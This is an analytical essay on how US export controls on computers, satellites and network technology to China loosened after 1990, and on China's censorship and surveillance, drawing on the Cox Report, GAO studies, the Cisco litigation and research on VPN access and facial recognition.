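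In February 1990, in response to the Tiananmen killings, Congress suspended arms sales to China, exports of satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, and any further easing of export controls. The president could waive the suspensions in the "national interest". The collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991 removed the original reason for selling China advanced technology. Yet the controls loosened in the 1990s, even though strategic and human rights concerns alone would have favored tightening them.

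### The limit on computers

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which measures how fast a machine can calculate in principle, not how well it handles a particular task. American companies needed a license to sell China computers above a set speed, and successive administrations kept raising that threshold.

| Date | License needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
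| 1993 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains how the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports in January 1996. Buyers in tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no license. Countries in tier 4, which Washington accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing. The administration put China in tier 3 with Russia, India and Israel.

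The administration relied on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common for any government to control, and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. It also found that many American military applications needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or more than 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore allow exports of the machines that governments could no longer control, while still restricting those needed for much of the demanding military work.

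GAO found little evidence behind these numbers. The researchers had not shown that the machines were uncontrollable, and they had not assessed what China could do with them, though the government had asked them to. Officials could not explain why they had picked 2,000 for military buyers. The Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had told it to. In June 1998, two and a half years after the change, an Energy Department study of nuclear weapons concluded that faster computers could help China's program more than any other country's, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests.

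Faster chips explain only part of the increase. William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export licensing, told senators that chip performance doubled every 18 months. At that rate, the 1993 limit of 195 MTOPS would have risen to about 780 by early 1996, not 7,000. That limit may have been too low to begin with, and manufacturers had learned to build machines that customers could speed up by adding processors. But the administration also made a judgment about how much risk to accept.

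The new rules left companies to work out whether a Chinese customer was civilian or military, which was hard because the Chinese army owned businesses. The government approved 395 export licenses for these computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 of them, all without an individual license. An IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine.

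In late 1997 Congress partly reversed the change. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. American inspectors also had to visit each machine after delivery. China had refused such visits until a summit in June 1998, when it agreed to consider them case by case.

### Satellites and the two departments

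The Reagan administration announced in September 1988 that it would let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. China's Long March rockets came from the same family as its intercontinental missiles. *China* (Kan, 2003), a chronology written for the Congressional Research Service, describes a CIA comparison of 11 categories of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles. Six were the same in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. The United States and China therefore signed an agreement on technology safeguards in December 1988, and a stricter replacement in 1993.

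American officials also disagreed about who should license the satellites. The State Department licenses weapons and puts security first. The Commerce Department licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, and also promotes exports. Licensing authority moved between them in four steps.

- **October 1992:** The Bush administration transferred ordinary communications satellites to Commerce. State kept those with any of nine sensitive features.
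- **October 1995:** Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that State should keep the sensitive ones.
- **March 1996:** Clinton overruled him, on the advice of Samuel Berger, then deputy national security adviser. The new rules took effect that autumn.
- **October 1998:** Clinton signed a defense bill that returned all the satellites to State from March 15, 1999, though he said he strongly opposed that provision.

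The Tiananmen suspension still applied whichever department issued the license, but presidents kept waiving it. Bush signed the first waiver in December 1989, six months after the killings. He and Clinton issued 13 in all, covering 20 satellite projects, and seven of them date from 1996.

### The rocket failures and the Cox Report

On February 15, 1996, a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral exploded after liftoff and hit a village. Chinese investigators traced the fault to a bad solder joint in the guidance system. Insurers wanted outside confirmation before they covered more launches, so Loral led a review by several satellite companies. The reviewers agreed with the Chinese diagnosis. Loral sent China their report before consulting the State Department, and later admitted that this was against its own policy.

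The insurers' demand was reasonable and served their interest in reliable rockets, but American security officials feared that Chinese rockets would become more reliable. In a 1998 review, government specialists worried less about the solder joint than about China's exposure to Western methods of diagnosing failures, which could help it improve all its missiles. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, though Kan's chronology does not establish how much American advice contributed.

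After *The New York Times* reported a criminal investigation of Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, the House voted 409 to 10 in June 1998 to create a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their findings unanimously and published a declassified version in May 1999. They made three main charges:

- China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads.
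- Hughes and Loral had given China missile know-how without the required licenses.
- Over at least 20 years, China had run a "serious, sustained" effort to acquire American technology, and it had harmed national security.

The evidence was strongest on the satellite companies. The committee printed a State Department assessment that Hughes engineers had discussed a 1995 launch failure with Chinese engineers without government monitors, and that the lessons applied to missiles. The Commerce Department had approved Hughes's report on the failure, which gave critics a concrete reason not to trust Commerce with the licenses. Loral settled civil charges for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development.

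Officials disagreed about the military value of the help. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said it had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The committee itself cleared Motorola of showing China how to build a dispenser for several satellites, which China might have adapted to carry several warheads.

The case on nuclear weapons was weaker. Specialists at Stanford objected in their assessment, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), that the committee had offered no evidence tracing Chinese weapons to American designs, and had not separated stolen information from what China had published, bought or worked out itself. They thought it extremely unlikely that China could build a new generation of warheads from stolen data without testing, which it had stopped in 1996. They also found that the committee had misread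 a policy for China's debt-ridden arms factories, which produced about 5 percent of industrial output, as a plan to make the whole economy serve the army. Alastair Iain Johnston, who wrote the chapter on that policy, later defended engagement in 2019.

The committee's forecast was also a worst case. The committee said China might have up to 100 intercontinental missiles within 15 years, and more than 1,000 warheads on them by 2015 if it pushed hard to put several on each. In 2015 the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 such missiles.

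Critics of the Cox Report could accept that American companies had broken the rules and still doubt that China had gained much. Neither they nor the report's defenders were arguing about whether satellite sales had made China freer.

### Why Washington loosened the controls

A government has little reason to ban a sale if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere, so the traditional test for dropping an export control was "foreign availability". The computer policy did badly on this test. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, Germany and Japan had similar controls, and only one foreign manufacturer, a German company, had sold such machines to tier 3 countries.

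Reinsch replied that the test was out of date for computers, in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Thousands of American machines were on sale in Europe and Asia, some secondhand over the internet, and China needed perhaps ten for a weapons program. Washington could not stop a determined buyer without restricting sales to its own allies.

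Experience with CoCom gives this argument some support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) finds that the committee did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are today. But Reinsch conceded that the old controls had kept out large machines that needed the manufacturer's support. His argument was strong for common workstations but weaker for the fastest computers the new limit allowed.

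He had another argument, usually called "run faster". American computer companies got about half their revenue from exports and less than a tenth of their business from the Pentagon. They spent their export profits on research, and the military bought the results. The Pentagon therefore needed "a strong, healthy domestic computing industry, which means one that is successfully exporting". If controls bankrupted the companies, he said, "the biggest loser is the Department of Defense, not the Chinese". He added that the Defense Department itself had recommended the 1995 policy.

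Meijer (2015), in *Actors, Coalitions, and the Making of Foreign Security Policy*, describes a growing coalition in Washington that favored lighter export controls to preserve American military superiority over a rising China. Its members expected China to improve its weapons and wanted the United States to improve its own faster, so their argument did not depend on China becoming friendly or democratic.

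The "run faster" argument justified free trade in computers with Europe much better than it justified a high limit for China, unless one also accepted Reinsch's view that machines sold to Europe would reach China anyway. Most sales went to countries that needed no license, and the 77 machines sold to China in 21 months could not have financed the industry's research. When GAO asked companies about the 1997 notification rule, none reported a lost sale.

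Lobbying had its clearest effect on satellites. In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. The State Department held that the sanctions blocked all satellite exports, while the Commerce Department held that they blocked none. Norman Augustine, the chairman of the satellite maker Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions "present U.S. companies as an unreliable supplier". The head of Hughes appealed to Clinton. In November Clinton allowed two of the blocked satellites, and in January 1994 he exempted commercial communications satellites from the sanctions. China did not make the new promise on missile exports that Washington wanted in return until that October.

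The exemption shows that business pressure could outweigh the administration's own weapons policy, though it does not show bribery. Loral's chairman was the Democrats' largest individual donor in 1996, but an internal Justice Department memo reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton's approval of a Loral satellite in 1998.

The claim that technology would spread freedom appears mainly in presidential speeches. In 1998, for example, Clinton said that some of the satellites beamed CNN into China, and he soon made larger claims for the internet. Reinsch did not mention Chinese politics when he gave senators four reasons for the computer policy: rapid technical change, the worldwide spread of the technology, machines that users could upgrade, and the limited military importance of computing power.

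The administration's six criteria for assigning countries to tiers covered weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and past licensing. They did not include human rights or elections, so two democracies, India and Israel, shared a tier with China. Congress had made human rights a condition in the satellite law, but presidents waived it 13 times.

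Commercial pressure, the "run faster" argument and the difficulty of controlling common machines therefore explain most of the loosening. In *Power and Plenty in US-China Strategic Competition*, Meijer (2016) adds China's own technical progress and the weakening of allied controls after CoCom closed in 1994. Hope that China would liberalize may still have mattered indirectly, by making China seem less dangerous. In January 1999 Reinsch complained that some in Congress wanted to return to the Cold War with a single adversary, "Only this time, it is China". But he was talking about the threat China posed to the United States, and an official could think that threat small without expecting China to hold elections.

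In 1998 Congress took authority over satellite exports away from the Commerce Department because of concerns about missiles, not disappointment that trade had failed to liberalize China. Two years later it granted China permanent normal trade relations. In September 2001 the second Bush administration imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked new licenses, and satellite exports stopped.

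Computer sales caused no comparable scandal, and the performance limits for exports kept rising. Clinton announced another increase in July 1999, two months after the Cox Report. GAO could not assess the justification because the administration had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". By 2002 the limit was almost a thousand times its 1993 level. Washington did not seriously try to hold back Chinese computing again until the chip controls that began in 2018.

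## The internet that was supposed to open China

Clinton argued that the internet would make China freer, a claim licensing officials had seldom made about computers or satellites. In his March 2000 speech on trade with China, he predicted that "liberty will spread by cell phone and cable modem". The number of Chinese internet addresses had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected more than 20 million by the end of 2000. Once China joined the WTO, it would abolish its tariffs on information technology by 2005, which would make the equipment cheaper. He acknowledged that the Chinese government was trying to control the internet. "Good luck!" he said, to laughter, and compared the effort to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

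Clinton also argued that the crackdown proved how much the internet threatened the status quo. That made his prediction very hard to refute, because he could count both an open Chinese internet and a censored one as evidence for it. He softened the prediction slightly a few weeks later, saying in an April speech transcribed by the US government news service USINFO (2000) that liberty would spread "in part" by phone and modem.

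The prediction also suited American exporters. A week before the March speech, Clinton had told technology workers in Virginia that they needed the Chinese market, and the White House's *Working To Open China's Markets* (2000) calls access to it vital to American leadership in information technology. On this view, selling China network equipment would both earn money and spread freedom.

Clinton was right about the growth, and even underestimated it. By 2016, China had about 721 million internet users on one of the most heavily censored networks in the world.

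### How the censorship works

The best-known part of the system is the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Nearly all internet traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a few gateways run by state-controlled companies, so the government can inspect it. When someone in Beijing requests a banned page, the filter has several ways to stop it from loading, and the user sees only that it failed. The filter can return a false address when the browser looks up the site's name, or discard any traffic to the site's real address. It can also scan the unencrypted part of the request for forbidden terms and send both computers a forged signal to close the connection.

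Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, write that the firewall began operating in 2003 as part of the Golden Shield, a larger project of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. During their research in 2015–2017, the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites, including Google, Facebook and YouTube, and nine of the 20 most popular news sites.

The government makes companies censor websites inside China, which the filter does not affect. In September 2000, within a week of the Senate's vote for PNTR, China's cabinet issued rules that held internet companies responsible for nine categories of banned content. The rules also required companies to keep records of their users for 60 days and hand them to the authorities on request. A company that leaves a banned post up can lose its license, so it has a strong reason to delete too much. The social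 networks Weibo and WeChat filter messages by keyword and remove others after publication.

Foreign companies faced the same demands. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing abroad a summary of the party's instructions on covering the Tiananmen anniversary. The verdict cited account information that Yahoo had supplied.

Blocking foreign sites also left room for Chinese ones. The ten busiest websites in China in 2017 were all Chinese, while only four of the top ten in Hong Kong and five in Taiwan were local. Someone who can search with Baidu, chat on WeChat and watch films on Youku has little everyday need for the blocked foreign versions, and the government can revoke the licenses of the companies that run these substitutes.

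People can get around the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. In the mid-2010s, some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, yet Chen and Yang report that only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought them. The government cut off some cheaper services during the national legislature's meeting each March but left most VPNs running, presumably because businesses needed them.

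To censor the internet, the Chinese government only had to make forbidden material inconvenient for most people and give them something else to do online. The Jell-O comparison wrongly implied that it had to block everything.

### Google's compromise

Google had offered search in Chinese since 2000, but the firewall often slowed or blocked it. In January 2006 the company launched Google.cn, a faster service based in China that left out results the government banned. The next month a House committee summoned Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco to a hearing titled "A Tool for Freedom or Suppression?", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Internet in China* (2006).

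Google's defense of Google.cn was a modest version of Clinton's argument. Elliot Schrage, its vice president for public affairs, conceded in *Testimony of Google Inc. before the Subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific* that self-censorship ran counter to the company's most basic values, but he thought the service would still make a "meaningful – though imperfect – contribution" to the information available to Chinese people. Google told users when it had removed results, and it kept its email service off servers in China so that police there could not demand the messages.

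Google had also promised, without setting a deadline, to watch conditions in China and reconsider if it could not achieve its aims. It did so on January 12, 2010, when Google (2010) announced that it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese results and might have to leave China. It explained that hackers in China had attacked Google and more than twenty other American companies, and that the government had spent the past year tightening limits on online speech. In a second statement that March, Google (2010) recalled that while investigating the attacks it had also found evidence that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China, probably after tricking them into giving up their passwords or infecting their computers.

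On March 22, Google began redirecting its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, while keeping its researchers and advertising sales staff in China (Deccan Herald's *Google moves Chinese site to Hong Kong, stops censoring results*). The firewall could now filter the results as they entered the mainland.

Google's two reasons for leaving are hard to separate, and some observers suspected a third. Google trailed Baidu, the market leader in China, so it had less to lose by leaving than a leader would have. But it still had roughly a third of the search market and gave up most of that share, which few other companies did over human rights.

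Google did not open the Chinese internet by staying or by leaving. While it stayed, it had to enforce rules it disliked, and after it left, Baidu took over most of its users and kept obeying the same rules. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google, drawn again by the market, was developing another censored search engine for China, called Dragonfly. After employees protested, the company told senators in 2019 that it had ended the project.

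### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Google censored its own service, but Cisco, an American network company, was accused of the more serious act of helping the police hunt people. The sanctions that Congress passed after Tiananmen barred the sale of police equipment to China, such as fingerprinting gear. They did not cover routers, which direct internet traffic and counted as ordinary commercial goods even when the police bought them.

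Documents leaked in 2008 showed that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity, according to the Associated Press. The AP's own 2025 investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize, found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state, with encouragement from administrations of both parties.

In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives in California. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* identifies the plaintiffs as 12 Chinese nationals and one American. They said Cisco had worked closely with the Chinese authorities on a system that let officials identify, arrest and torture believers. Some said their torturers used personal information from Golden Shield databases, according to the case summary by Oyez, a legal archive. Cisco denies wrongdoing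 and says it does not customize its products for repression.

The suit relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over some violations of international law. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it found the case had too little connection to the United States. An appeals court revived much of it in 2023.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three. It held that judges may not create new grounds for suing under the 1789 law, and that a separate law on torture does not let victims sue people who merely helped the torturers, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). In 2004 the court had suggested that some new human rights claims might succeed, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this class of claims was "a null set", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's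 *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) reports. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had closed the courthouse to virtually every future victim who relied on the 1789 law.

The Supreme Court of the United States issued its formal judgment, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (2026), in July and sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the ruling. No court has tried the allegations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, a former American ambassador who had backed the plaintiffs regretted that the justices had not let lower courts examine the evidence. Victims abroad must now rely mostly on Congress and the export licensing authorities to restrain American sellers.

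### An experiment on uncensored access

Americans hoped that Chinese people would use the internet to find information their government withheld, and that the information would change their political views. Yuyu Chen of Peking University and David Yang, now at Harvard, tested both ideas in Beijing from November 2015 to April 2017 and published the results in the *American Economic Review* (Chen and Yang 2019).

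The researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates, 1,490 at one of China's top universities and 317 at a slightly lower-ranked one. They set aside 331 who already used tools to evade the firewall, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

| Group | Students | Free VPN for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
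| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The study randomly assigned 1,476 students, though summaries differ on the number. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* gives 1,400, which is close to the 1,372 who completed the last survey. But that group includes some students outside the random assignment, who already had their own tools for bypassing censorship.

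The free VPN was a premium service worth $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. Students received newsletters about blocked news sites for the first two months. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by answering a question whose answer was on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with a VPN visited, and they told the students that the service kept records.

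Access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Only 55 percent of the access-only group activated the VPN, while 86 percent of the students who won a free Youku subscription in the same lottery activated it within a week. Active VPN users spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

The quizzes changed this, though the newsletters did not. Students with both access and encouragement who had activated the VPN read the *Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week during the quiz months. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and at the end 23 percent of the group paid to renew the VPN. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week.

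By the final survey, these students also thought differently from students who had not been reading foreign news.

| Final survey | Other students | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of China's growth in 2017 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Trust in the central government (0–10) | about 7.4 | about 5.8 |
| Plan to apply to graduate school abroad | 21% | 35% |

Students in this group answered about 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven, on recent events that the Chinese media had censored. They were also more likely to say that China's political system needed fundamental change. Across all the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured, the median student in the group moved from the 47th percentile of the whole sample to the 55th, a moderate shift.

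The new beliefs were not always more accurate. Students in this group expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, but it finished at 3,307. They also overestimated American growth by more than the other students did. They had learned facts their government hid, but had also absorbed a foreign newspaper's gloomier view of China.

The researchers addressed some obvious objections. Students did not appear to be hiding their real opinions, since 69.7 percent did not fully trust the central government when the survey method concealed individual answers, against 68.9 percent when they were asked directly. About a quarter of the original sample dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in every group. The encouragement-only group resembled the controls, so the newsletters alone had not taught students what the researchers wanted to hear.

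The experiment has other limits. Its participants were mostly elite students, whose families may have gained more than most from the existing system, and 2016 was an unusually eventful year. It also started after more than a decade of censorship, so it cannot show how Chinese readers would have behaved if the government had never built the firewall. Censorship itself may have lowered demand for foreign news. The researchers suspect that students underestimated what foreign news could tell them because they had never seen much of it.

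The results partly support Clinton's argument. Information did change minds, as he expected, but most students did not look for it even when it was free and one click away. "We need to tell people where to look", Yang told the American Economic Association. Clinton had also expected people whose minds had changed to demand a greater say at home, but these students were no more likely to join protests than before, and many planned to leave the country.

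If a student read about a censored event, a roommate became about 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang put this rate into a simple model and found that the news would not reach the whole student population even if many more students were given a free VPN. Giving every student both the VPN and the encouragement would have informed nearly all of them, but the government would probably have responded by tightening control.

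### Unrest, cameras and software

Chinese authorities censored what people could learn, and facial recognition also gave the police a way to gather information about them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese officials buy the technology to suppress unrest, and whether these purchases help the industry innovate.

The researchers used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and matched them with 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. To measure innovation, they counted the new software products each company had registered with the government.

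Their basic comparison works like this:

police purchases of facial recognition next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + effect of the place + effect of the date + other factors

The place effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a rich port and a poor farming area, and the date effect removes national trends. β then measures how much more than usual a place buys after more unrest than usual. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of ordinary variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Police also bought more surveillance cameras. Departments that had bought the software later hired fewer officers, with a larger share of them at desks.

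Unrest and purchases might still rise together because of a third factor, such as a local economic boom. The researchers therefore used the weather, which can provoke or discourage crowds but does not depend on police budgets. They used an algorithm to find the local conditions, such as thunder and rain, that predicted unrest on days when people elsewhere in China were already protesting. Unrest predicted by the weather was also followed by more purchases, with a larger β of about 0.35 to 0.38.

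They used the weather again to test whether facial recognition reduces unrest. In a place with an average stock of police facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather that favors unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. Facial recognition bought by other agencies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that police use mattered.

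The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (an increase of 48.6 percent), including programs for shops and other private customers. Police contracts can give a company access to huge sets of face images and video, and it can reuse what it learns from them. Companies with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such a place came from another part of the government.

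The finding on suppression is weaker than the finding on purchases. The weather was random, but the police chose how much technology to buy, so places with a large stock of it may differ in other ways that calm unrest. Some of the estimates are marginally significant. Beraja and colleagues inferred the political motive from when contracts were signed, since no contract states one, and their news database can miss events. They also warn that they have not shown that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They looked only at facial recognition, so they could not tell whether the contracts drew money and talent away from other research.

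With those limits, the study contradicts three parts of the argument Clinton made in 2000. He said that in a knowledge economy, innovation and political empowerment would inevitably go together, but in this industry innovation and political control reinforced each other. He took hope from officials in Shenyang who answered a protest by letting some residents vote, whereas the officials in this study answered protests by buying surveillance equipment. He also expected the party to have "fewer instruments" for controlling people once they stopped working for state firms. Instead, companies, many of them private, were selling the party new ones.

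### The Xinjiang listings

China used surveillance most intensely in Xinjiang, the western region home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From 2017, the authorities there detained a million or more people in camps, by common estimates. Police combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out residents for investigation.

On October 7, 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List for their part in this campaign. Exports to organizations on the list need a license, which the department usually refuses. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Hikvision, Megvii and Yitu are all in the data for *AI-tocracy*, though the paper's results on innovation hold without the contracts from Xinjiang.

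The Commerce Department had created the list in 1997 for organizations linked to weapons programs, and later extended it to other threats to American security or foreign policy. The Tiananmen sanctions had already limited exports of police equipment over human rights. But the new listings covered almost anything subject to American export law, including ordinary chips, and they named the companies that made the surveillance systems as well as the police who used them. The department added more companies over Xinjiang in 2020 and 2021. The broader limits on Chinese chips that took shape in the same years were mainly for military reasons.

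The listings hurt some companies more than others. Megvii's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong stalled. Hikvision had stockpiled parts, and its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021. Most of its customers were in China, and it could replace many American components.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the action would keep American technology, which he called a product of individual liberty, from being used against minorities. In 2000 the White House had expected technology sales to spread liberty in China, but the government was now restricting them to protect people from the technology. The immediate cause was what the police were doing in Xinjiang, not China's failure to hold elections. Human rights were not always the priority. President Trump said in a 2020 interview that he had held off on sanctioning Chinese officials over the camps because he was negotiating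 a trade deal.

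## Research collaboration and student exchange

SenseTime and Megvii, two of the AI companies that Washington put on the Entity List over Xinjiang, owed part of their expertise to a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing. SenseTime's founder had led a research group there, and Megvii's chief scientist had worked there for more than a decade. By the time the companies were listed, American universities, companies and government agencies had been training Chinese scientists and working with them for forty years. This cooperation officially began on January 31, 1979, when President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on science and technology.

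### What each side wanted in 1979

Carter's officials explained their reasons in now-declassified memoranda. His science adviser, Frank Press, proposed the opening to China in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Adviser for Science and Technology (Press)*, before the two countries had diplomatic relations. He expected it to win American firms a larger share of the Chinese market and to strengthen China against the Soviet Union. He also wanted ties with younger Chinese scientists, because most of those who had trained in America were over 65, and he worried that Western Europe and Japan would act first. The memorandum does not mention changing Chinese politics.

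Press led a 14-member delegation to Beijing in July 1978, as the White House had announced in *United States Delegation's Visit to the People's Republic of China* (1978). Deng surprised him there by asking the United States to take 700 science students immediately and tens of thousands later, according to *Transfer of scientific knowledge begins*, an extract from *The Hundred-Year Marathon* by Michael Pillsbury, a prominent critic of engagement.

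Washington accepted Chinese students but was cautious about sharing technology. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Policy Review Committee*, Press proposed offering China a fairly low-capacity communications satellite and going slowly on sensitive subjects such as the design of wind tunnels, which aircraft engineers use. China would pay for whatever benefited it. Carter's policy, set out in the Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC 43*, was to receive up to 700 Chinese students and scholars by the fall of 1979, favor less sensitive topics, and avoid raising Chinese hopes for equipment that Washington would refuse to supply.

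Deng wanted that equipment. At breakfast with Carter's cabinet on the day of the signing, he said that many Chinese facilities dated from the 1950s and asked for technology from "the late 1970's rather than the early 1970's", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Fang Yi, the vice premier in charge of science, had asked to visit the aircraft makers Douglas and Lockheed on the same trip, according to a memo to Carter, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. At the same breakfast, Joseph Califano, the secretary responsible for education, mentioned that American colleges had "excess capacity" and would like more foreign students.

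The *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979), reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, covers agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering. It provides for student exchanges and joint research under a commission that would ordinarily meet once a year. The two governments left intellectual property to later accords and allowed researchers to share results with scientists everywhere unless an accord provided otherwise. The agreement would last five years and could be extended.

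Its stated aims are prosperity, scientific progress and friendly relations. The closest thing to a political hope in the records of the time is a memo to Carter from Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, which Davis quotes. Vance expected ties to last longer if China joined a community of mainly non-communist nations. This hope concerned China's alignment abroad, so it belongs to the weak version of the bet.

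### The students as a hope for political change

Most Chinese students in America had to go home for two years after finishing their studies. After the Tiananmen killings, Representative Nancy Pelosi sponsored a bill to lift the requirement so that none would have to return to persecution. President George H. W. Bush rejected the bill in November 1989 but protected the students by administrative order. In his *Memorandum of Disapproval* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library), he wrote that as many as 80,000 Chinese had studied or done research in the United States, and that exchanging "technical skills and ideas" served the national interest.

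Bush's officials went further in defending the policy, arguing that students who went home might become a force for change (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In a memoir that the media company CAFE quotes, Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later described the students' contact with American values as one of the strongest reasons to hope that China would change from within. He feared that Pelosi's bill would lead Beijing to end the exchange. The hope was also a useful argument in a fight with Congress, though nothing suggests that he didn't mean it.

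Scowcroft's reasoning depended on the students going back. The first 52 visiting scholars, who arrived in December 1978, all returned, and many came to lead their fields, according to a memoir by one of them in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai magazine. Later students mostly stayed. In 1992, Congress let those who had been in the country around the time of Tiananmen become permanent residents. Michael Finn, a labor economist at the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, found that 92 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2002 were still in the United States five years later. The exchange was adding scientists to American laboratories much faster than it could send reformers back to China. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing is consistent with this, since the students whose views changed most were also more likely to plan to leave.

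### Growth, and Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

According to the National Academies, universities were unsure at first what to do with their Chinese visitors, many of them senior scientists who enrolled in no courses. By 1987 about 17,000 Chinese students and scholars were on American campuses. The number of Chinese students peaked at about 372,500 in 2019–20 and had fallen to about 266,000 by 2024–25. China also became American scientists' most frequent foreign partner, and around 2020 roughly a quarter of their internationally co-authored papers had a Chinese co-author. American companies opened laboratories in China, including IBM in 1995 and Google in 2017.

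Among foreign companies' research labs in China, Microsoft's had the greatest influence on AI. It opened in 1998 and later took the name Microsoft Research Asia. Its best-known work is ResNet, a 2015 neural network design by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun. Neural networks process data through a stack of layers. In principle, a deeper network can do anything a shallower one can, because its extra layers could pass their input along unchanged. But the four researchers found that a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on its training examples, because the extra layers failed to learn to do this.

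Their remedy was a shortcut that adds each block's input to its output:

output = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is the change the block learns to make. A block with nothing useful to add only has to push F(x) toward zero, which is easy to learn. The researchers could then train a 152-layer network, which won the main image recognition contest of 2015. Google's researchers put the same kind of shortcut in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and DeepMind used it in the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

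The people spread as widely as the idea did.

| Researcher | At the laboratory | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | First director | Head of Google China, founder of the AI company 01.AI |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Director | President of Baidu |
| Harry Shum | Director | Head of AI and research at Microsoft in the United States |
| Wang Jian | Assistant managing director | Founder of Alibaba's cloud business |
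| Tang Xiao'ou | Led the visual computing group | Founder of SenseTime |
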